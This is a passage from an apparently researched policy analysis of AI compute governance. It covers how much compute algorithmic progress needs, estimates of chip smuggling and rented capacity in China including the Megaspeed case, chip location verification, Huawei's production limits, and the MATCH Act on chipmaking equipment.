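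Running an open model for many users still takes a lot of hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that releasing a model does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because most people can't afford the specialised chips to run it. They also expect developers to get better at splitting a training run across dispersed sites, which would make the run harder to detect but would not reduce the total compute it needs.

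### How much compute it takes to invent a method

Supporters of compute governance also argue that researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on chips should also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* and found less support for it than one might expect from an advocate of strict limits.

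Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of the models. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

The innovations often required little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% of its top speed could repeat them in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. One of these was ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing a model's parameters and the other values stored during training among many chips. Testing it still required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

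Barnett then asked which innovations the researchers could still have developed under a strict compute limit. If the limit had been the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, they could still have developed about half. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't do much to slow it in rival countries.

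However, compute requirements are growing. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose by about 2.5× a year, while hardware speed rose by 2.1×. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew by only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need around 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s. Limits below that level could then have more effect.

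The study probably understates how much compute research takes in practice. Barnett counted only published experiments, not the failed ones that preceded them or later full-scale tests, which can be essential. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. The study also left out closed models and post-training. But researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less, stop bad experiments sooner and look for ideas that suit small computers. The reply is therefore strongest for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, which help small developers least anyway.

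### The evidence of late 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models in Pachocki's data. The analysis, done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

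A graph of loss against time can't show whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods. Under ordinary scaling laws, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a sudden acceleration would take a very large increase in compute, a real advance in methods, or both. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests both were involved. In this account, OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips it already had. gw presents this as the leading explanation until a better one is found, not as established fact.

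This account would fit the view that compute still matters, but it would also show that owning chips is not enough, because OpenAI had plenty of them during the two years when its loss hardly changed. The acceleration may also be partly a measurement error. The test used a small amount of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports that this worries the philosopher Toby Ord, but doubts that it explains the acceleration.

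Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on an internal capability index, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much each factor contributed.

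AI companies' purchases, which may be better evidence than their statements, suggest that capability still depends on large amounts of compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. If better methods were a good substitute for chips, the companies with the best methods should be less eager to buy more. However, some of this compute is used to serve customers, so not all of the spending is evidence that training needs more.

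Customer demand is one reason chips matter. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This shortage supports RAND's view that the American advantage lies in total compute. But as each new chip runs more agents, a small group can also do more with a few chips.

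The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing limits based on pretraining loss instead of compute. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a FLOP limit, this would account for better training methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also pointed out that such a limit would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. An outside inspector can't measure loss by counting chips, so the developer would have to provide access to the model.

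### Leading and catching up

The evidence for the first claim, that compute decides who leads, is fairly strong. Large clusters benefit from new methods at least as much as small ones, the leading companies keep buying chips, and followers rely partly on what the leaders have discovered. Compute is not the only factor, as OpenAI's two difficult years suggest, but a country that falls far behind in chips will find it hard to take the lead and even harder to run its models at the leaders' scale.

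The second claim holds only for a limited time. By the formula at the start of this section, cutting a rival's compute tenfold delays it by about two years if methods improve by 3× a year, and by seven months if they improve by 60×. A further tenfold cut adds only the same delay. The delay will probably be shorter if the rival can distil a stronger model. Once someone releases the weights, the delay ends for anyone with enough chips to run them. In 2026, that release typically took about four months.

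A regulator should therefore ask what kind of danger a capability poses. An attacker who wants thousands of AI agents to break into computer networks at once still needs a lot of chips after the model becomes public, and a cloud provider could refuse to supply them. Someone who wants help with one pathogen may need only a small cluster for a few days. Controls on training compute mainly delay this second danger, as Sastry and colleagues accept. Safety from it depends heavily on whether developers release the model or let someone steal it.

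## How much do chip controls leak?

Chip controls delay a rival only if they keep chips out of its reach, and many chips have gotten through. The best public estimates suggest that smugglers supplied between a quarter and a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rented perhaps a million H100-equivalents in other countries, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. All these estimates have wide ranges, and the largest smuggling cases behind them have not gone to trial.

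### The Megaspeed case

On paper, Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, cites press reports that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. As a Singaporean company, it could buy advanced chips without a US licence, whereas a company with a Chinese parent needed one under the headquarters test that BIS introduced in October 2023.

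Some of the suspicion comes from the timing. According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by the New York Times, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly formed Singaporean company about three weeks after BIS announced that test. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $33 million in assets, then signed up Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. A new cloud company can legitimately grow by borrowing against a contract with one large customer, so the finances are a warning sign but not proof by themselves.

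Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for, mostly from the Blackwell generation, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI's model allows for any share of them, from none to all, having reached China.

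Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire names Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, as a possible source. Inspur is on the Entity List, but US rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

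Prosecutors first linked Megaspeed to smuggling on 8 December 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, and an expansion of the March case against a co-founder and a sales manager of the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three men diverted Nvidia-equipped servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the co-founder had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). At the usual eight chips each, those servers would hold about 8,000 chips. The March indictment valued all the diverted servers in the case at $2.5 billion.

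The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while the other two men are fugitives. A broker charged in March signed a plea agreement in September. The new indictment charges neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Beijing calls the espionage allegations baseless. No court has yet established who really controlled the company or how many of its chips reached China.

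### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips, and Tom's Hardware quoted the company making the same claim. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

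Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. The dates are consistent with this, since Nvidia cut Megaspeed off a month after his May statement. He said suspicion arose when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

But Huang's May statement was about chip diversion in general, and evidence of that was already public. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a House committee that industry sources had told him of large-scale H100 smuggling by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight separate networks that year. Huang's beliefs about one customer do not explain why he dismissed all this evidence.

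Huang also testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. The legal question is partly what Nvidia knew or chose to ignore, and McGuire says significant questions remain about whether the company overlooked warning signs. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, and the December charges do not accuse him or Nvidia of involvement. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but, according to McGuire, did not get a number.

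### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Official records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips identified by name in the documents, and says its totals almost certainly understate the problem.

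Researchers therefore have to estimate the rest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based its estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) on the Chinese resale market. CNAS multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales per seller and got a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these listings patchy and probably unreliable.

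ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. News of the Super Micro indictment broke while its analyst was working on the model, and adding that one case raised the median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

Epoch AI made one estimate from the resale market and another from known cases of diversion. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Some of these allegations may be wrong, and other smuggling has never come to light. A rough version of the calculation is

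T = A / d

where T is the true total, A is the amount in credible allegations and d is the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints, and removing another fifth for inaccurate reports, leaves an A of about 150,000. If d is 25%, the total is about 600,000. If d is 80%, it is only 190,000, and if d is 10%, it is 1.5 million.

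Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median estimate of 25% for this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full model gives a median of 530,000 from the diversion cases and 700,000 from the resale market. The two estimates are fairly close, although they rely on some of the same press reports.

Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the larger estimates. At the prices in the Super Micro case, servers worth that much would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

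Estimates of rented capacity are even less certain, because cloud companies do not publish their sales to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up known and reported projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for others that nobody has found. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) set the lower limit at the capacity Chinese companies rent according to press reports. The upper limit is all the compute that anyone could rent commercially, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

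| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Compute rented abroad, using data from 2025 and early 2026 | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000–1.8 million |
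| King | Compute rented abroad, May 2026 | About 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000–9 million |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except King's, which are lower and upper limits.

### Is the leakage marginal?

Chip controls leak heavily in China's case. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese factories supplied about 904,000 of these, legal imports 460,000, smuggling 452,000 and rented capacity in foreign data centres just over a million. Smuggling and renting together roughly doubled what China would otherwise have had. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the compute that Chinese models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

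The leakage is much smaller than the American supply. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what xAI had at the end of 2025. David Feith cites estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, an American lead of 43 to 111 times. If smugglers bring in as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025 (480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 190,000 B300s), that lead would fall to 20 to 27 times, leaving aside legal imports and other Chinese chipmakers. Smuggling on this scale would considerably reduce the ratio between American and Chinese supplies of new chips, but most of the absolute gap in computing power would remain.

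The same quantity of chips matters more to a safety regulator or a treaty inspector. About 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so 660,000 could complete 20 such runs at once if their owners pooled them. Many owners probably can't pool theirs, because they bought a few hundred chips at a time. But Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro case alone involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four such runs. A policy of denying chips to a rival can succeed despite a leak of this size if the rival remains far behind, but a limit meant to prevent any unauthorised 10²⁶ FLOP run cannot.

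### Why enforcement is hard

BIS is a small agency for the amount of trade it polices. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees for all US export controls, including those on AI chips. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth 13 times that budget. BIS also relied on one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, who would have had to check Megaspeed's sites along with every other kind of controlled export. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the agency's resources with the sums in four federal chip cases brought since 2025.

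BIS has so few inspectors that it depends on sellers to check their buyers, but Nvidia often sells to a server maker and does not deal with the final buyer. Huang told senators that any leak probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). He described the supply chain fairly, but each company in it, like a cloud provider, gets paid whether or not it questions its buyers, and one that refuses a suspicious buyer may lose the order to a competitor. Megaspeed apparently kept getting chips after Nvidia refused to supply it.

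Other governments control much of the route to China. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten its rules, according to Fortune (2025). Once a chip is in China, its owner can sell it openly, because reselling controlled American chips is legal there.

Prosecution is also slow. Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner in November 2023, lost Nvidia's business in June 2025 and first appeared in an indictment in December 2026. By then its oldest chips were two generations behind the best ones. Courts can still deter American executives, who face long prison sentences, but they have little power over defendants who stay in China.

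### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make chips easier to trace. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would give BIS 180 days after it became law to start requiring that advanced chips be equipped for location verification before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its security features. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it was part of the annual defence bill, which had not become law as of 9 December 2026.

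One way to verify location is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

D = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 kilometres. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The test works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply is ambiguous, because ordinary network delays could also cause it.

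The lack of a response is also ambiguous. If all 136,000 of Megaspeed's processors had been subject to such a check, BIS could have noticed within weeks that tens of thousands were not responding. Some might have been in boxes, awaiting a building or a power connection, so an inspector would still have had to visit. The check would help a small inspection force decide where to look.

In August 2025 Nvidia argued strongly against building backdoors and "kill switches" into chips. It raised much the same security objection as Ball does to monitors inside chips, and added that customers would stop trusting American technology. A location check is less intrusive because it doesn't need to disable the chip or read what the chip is computing, but any added software or secret key gives attackers another target. Huang told senators about Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own system for locating chips,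 which weakens any claim that tracking is impractical. However, when Nvidia described software of this kind in December 2025, installation was optional for customers, and smugglers would not install it.

Even a perfect location check would miss the larger channel, renting, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its paperwork says it is. To find such use, officials need information about customers, which the November rule obliges data centres and chip sellers to consider. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies report their Chinese customers to the government, partly so that officials no longer have to guess how much those customers rent. Checks on new chips would also do little about the millions already sold, unless their owners accepted a software update.

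Some other fixes are less technical. BIS could require a licence for sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, and Congress could pay for more inspectors. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. That count would probably narrow the range of estimates more than any new model would.

### Fragile controls or weak enforcement?

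Critics and defenders of export controls draw opposite conclusions from the same cases. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* treats the two American smuggling cases of March 2026 as signs of a broader trend and as evidence of the controls' limits. On this view, the chips are so valuable and easy to resell that new routes will always replace old ones. McGuire blames a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and a system that leaves enforcement to private companies, which implies that better enforcement would work.

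Past forecasts partly support the critics. CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year, and said the ideal maximum was tens or hundreds. CNAS's later median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. But the United States had hardly tried strong enforcement in those years, when a company with $33 million in assets could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence.

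The controls seem to make chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. In two deals for which Epoch AI lists both the original and the resale value, Chinese buyers paid about $103 million for hardware worth $50 million, and $230 million for hardware worth $180 million, markups of 106% and 28%. They also had to do without Nvidia's technical support. A well-funded AI company could still afford these markups.

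The crackdown of late 2026 is a test of the two explanations. If weak enforcement was the main problem, smuggling should fall and stay low while the markup rises, because buyers still want the chips but fewer are available. If the controls are inherently fragile, smuggling should recover within a few months at a similar markup, and a gap like the one in Malaysia's trade figures should appear in another country's.

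Researchers would need to track prices as well as quantities, because US policy is also changing demand. Legal sales of the H200 give Chinese companies less reason to smuggle, while limits on renting chips give them more. If smuggling and the markup on smuggled chips both fell, it would probably be mainly because buyers had found legal chips or good Chinese ones, rather than because of enforcement.

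## Do export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Smuggled and rented chips still come from the American supply chain. A more lasting way around the controls is for China to make its own chips. Critics say the controls are pushing it to do that, and that each use of the American chokepoint therefore weakens it.

### Nvidia's argument

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

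On this view, a ban on Nvidia's best chips sends its customers to Huawei, which can use the revenue to design better chips. A shortage also makes it easier for Chinese officials to justify subsidies. Most importantly for Nvidia, programmers who can use its CUDA software have little reason to use CANN, Huawei's less mature equivalent. If they have to use CANN for long enough, they will help Huawei fix it, and Nvidia may never win them back. Huawei could then sell its chips and software together abroad. It is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

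Huawei has gained customers. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). However, Nvidia is easier to outsell there because it can't offer its best products.

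A stronger argument is that export controls could improve Huawei's software by pushing Chinese developers to use its chips. Nvidia improved its CUDA software partly because leading AI companies kept pushing its chips to their limits and finding faults, as Epoch AI explains in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and may share more about their models because they often publish them anyway. Progress has been limited so far. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

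### What China wanted before October 2022

Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls began. It set up its first big national chip fund in 2014. The $47.5 billion fund it announced in May 2024 was the third round of state investment in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

This shows that the United States did not create the policy, but American pressure may still have affected it. China set up the second fund in 2019, a few months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and the third fund was the largest. Without the controls, China might well have spent some of this money later or on something else.

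China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. Caixin Global's *Four things to know* (2024) reports that industry groups advised caution about them in December 2024, after the United States tightened its controls. The government later discouraged purchases of the H20, which Washington had decided to allow. The think tank IFP expects China to keep creating demand for its own chipmakers, for instance by restricting American chips in critical infrastructure, and so expects that more Nvidia sales would do little to slow those chipmakers.

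This is a serious problem for Nvidia's argument, because selling to China can't keep it dependent if Beijing limits what Chinese companies buy. Nvidia's supporters could answer that Beijing became so wary only because Washington had shown it was willing to cut off supply. If both points are right, as they may be, the controls helped make Beijing wary, but lifting them now would not restore the market Nvidia had in 2022.

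Chinese companies don't necessarily share their government's priorities. Developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, and some pay smugglers a large markup. Demand for Huawei's chips therefore depends partly on policy in both Beijing and Washington.

### Announcements and output

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters earlier than planned. It also named a chip for 2029, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The dates and specifications are only promises, so researchers who want to know how much computing power Huawei is adding now have to estimate its output from reports about its suppliers.

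Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's 2025 figure matches McGuire's deliberately generous assumption, so Huawei seems to have made more chips than most outsiders expected.

Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, though. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on the 4-bit arithmetic that both chips support. If the better version of the 950 costs $20,000, the B300 costs about twice as much and delivers about 3.4 times the performance per dollar. Huawei's total 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

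Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by the memory each chip uses. The last column is based on each chip's speed.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | About 340,000 |
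| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |

Chips that use memory China can make itself account for about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of those H100-equivalents come from the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth.

Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce. Chinese designers together would therefore add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 5% of the combined total for China and Nvidia. Their share of the world's new AI compute must be even lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also make chips.

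China has more computing power than this suggests, because it also buys chips from abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at the end of 2025 at just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may explain much of the difference.

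### Memory, yield and lithography

The supply of HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then rely on smugglers and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 a month in 2028.

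Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of inference, the share would be about 3%. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least twelve times its 2028 output, though still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. China could therefore build a large chip industry even if it falls further behind Nvidia.

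Processor supply is less of a constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the foundry SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year.

SMIC's problem is the quality of its process. N+3, its most advanced process in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC takes about three on similar processes.

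SMIC doesn't publish its yield, but a standard formula shows why a high defect rate hurts AI chips more than phone chips. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, only about 18% of dies the size of those in the 910C (665 square millimetres) would work. The 950 has smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres, and about 35% of those would work. This is probably why Huawei shrank them. Many of the 910C's larger dies had come from TSMC, while the 950 depends mostly on SMIC.

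SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines are *immersion* machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer several times, which adds cost and chances for error. China is trying to build its own EUV machines. A team in Shenzhen reportedly completed a prototype in 2025 that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have usable machines until after 2030.

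Huawei's workaround is to stack two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, and Chinese companies seem to be buying a lot of them. Besi, a leading supplier, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. This is a fairly clear case of controls redirecting Chinese engineering, as the critics would expect. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

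### Why a machine matters more than a chip

An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones come out, while a lithography machine can keep printing chips for decades. If China imports 100,000 H200s, it gains roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents once. If it instead imports enough equipment to process another 10,000 wafers a month, it can add to its supply every year. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. At a yield of 35%, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. The factory could make three million chips a year, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

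It would need enough memory to go with them, which Huawei doesn't have now. But memory factories run on imported machines too, so the same reasoning applies to them.

One can consistently favour selling China some chips while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines, because a chip sale might take revenue from Huawei, whereas a machine sale helps Huawei's suppliers produce more. McGuire and IFP both credit American and allied equipment controls with holding back Chinese production, though they also oppose selling China powerful chips.

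The substitution argument also applies to equipment, since a Chinese factory that can't buy a foreign machine becomes a customer for a Chinese toolmaker. But replacing the machines is likely to take longer than replacing a chip design. ASML took about two decades to develop EUV lithography, even though it could buy parts from anywhere.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Governments could stop this work to reduce the output of machines that China already owns. Chinese engineers would then have a strong reason to learn to do it themselves, and after a few years the restriction might have little effect.

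The United States can't control this equipment effectively without the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML dominates immersion lithography, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron sells several other kinds of tool. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and has required licences for its more advanced immersion machines since 2023. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. But both countries still allow some sales and servicing that the United States forbids American companies to do.

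### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, aims to close this gap. The original bill would have barred anyone in China from buying the most essential chipmaking equipment, including immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve features into very cold wafers. It would also have restricted exports and servicing for all factories run by five companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, according to the Office of Senator Kim. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching rules. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign machines that use American software, technology or components (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

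Lawmakers have since weakened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a revised version kept the countrywide ban on ASML's immersion machines but made a concession on cryogenic etching tools. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out, though, that existing American rules already cover those tools when they are going to advanced factories. An amended text that the US House of Representatives (2026) published in April would have allies deny licences by default for equipment going to key factories, but only require a licence for servicing it.

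The version in the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, is also softer than the original. McGuire said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Three days earlier, McGuire had written that the act would end exports of all of ASML's immersion machines to China. The act was not yet law on 9 December.

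The Dutch government was still trying to stop the measure. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue and that the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the measure in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The title refers to a senator's suggestion that the measure might be left out of the defence bill, but the text released later that day made this suggestion out of date.

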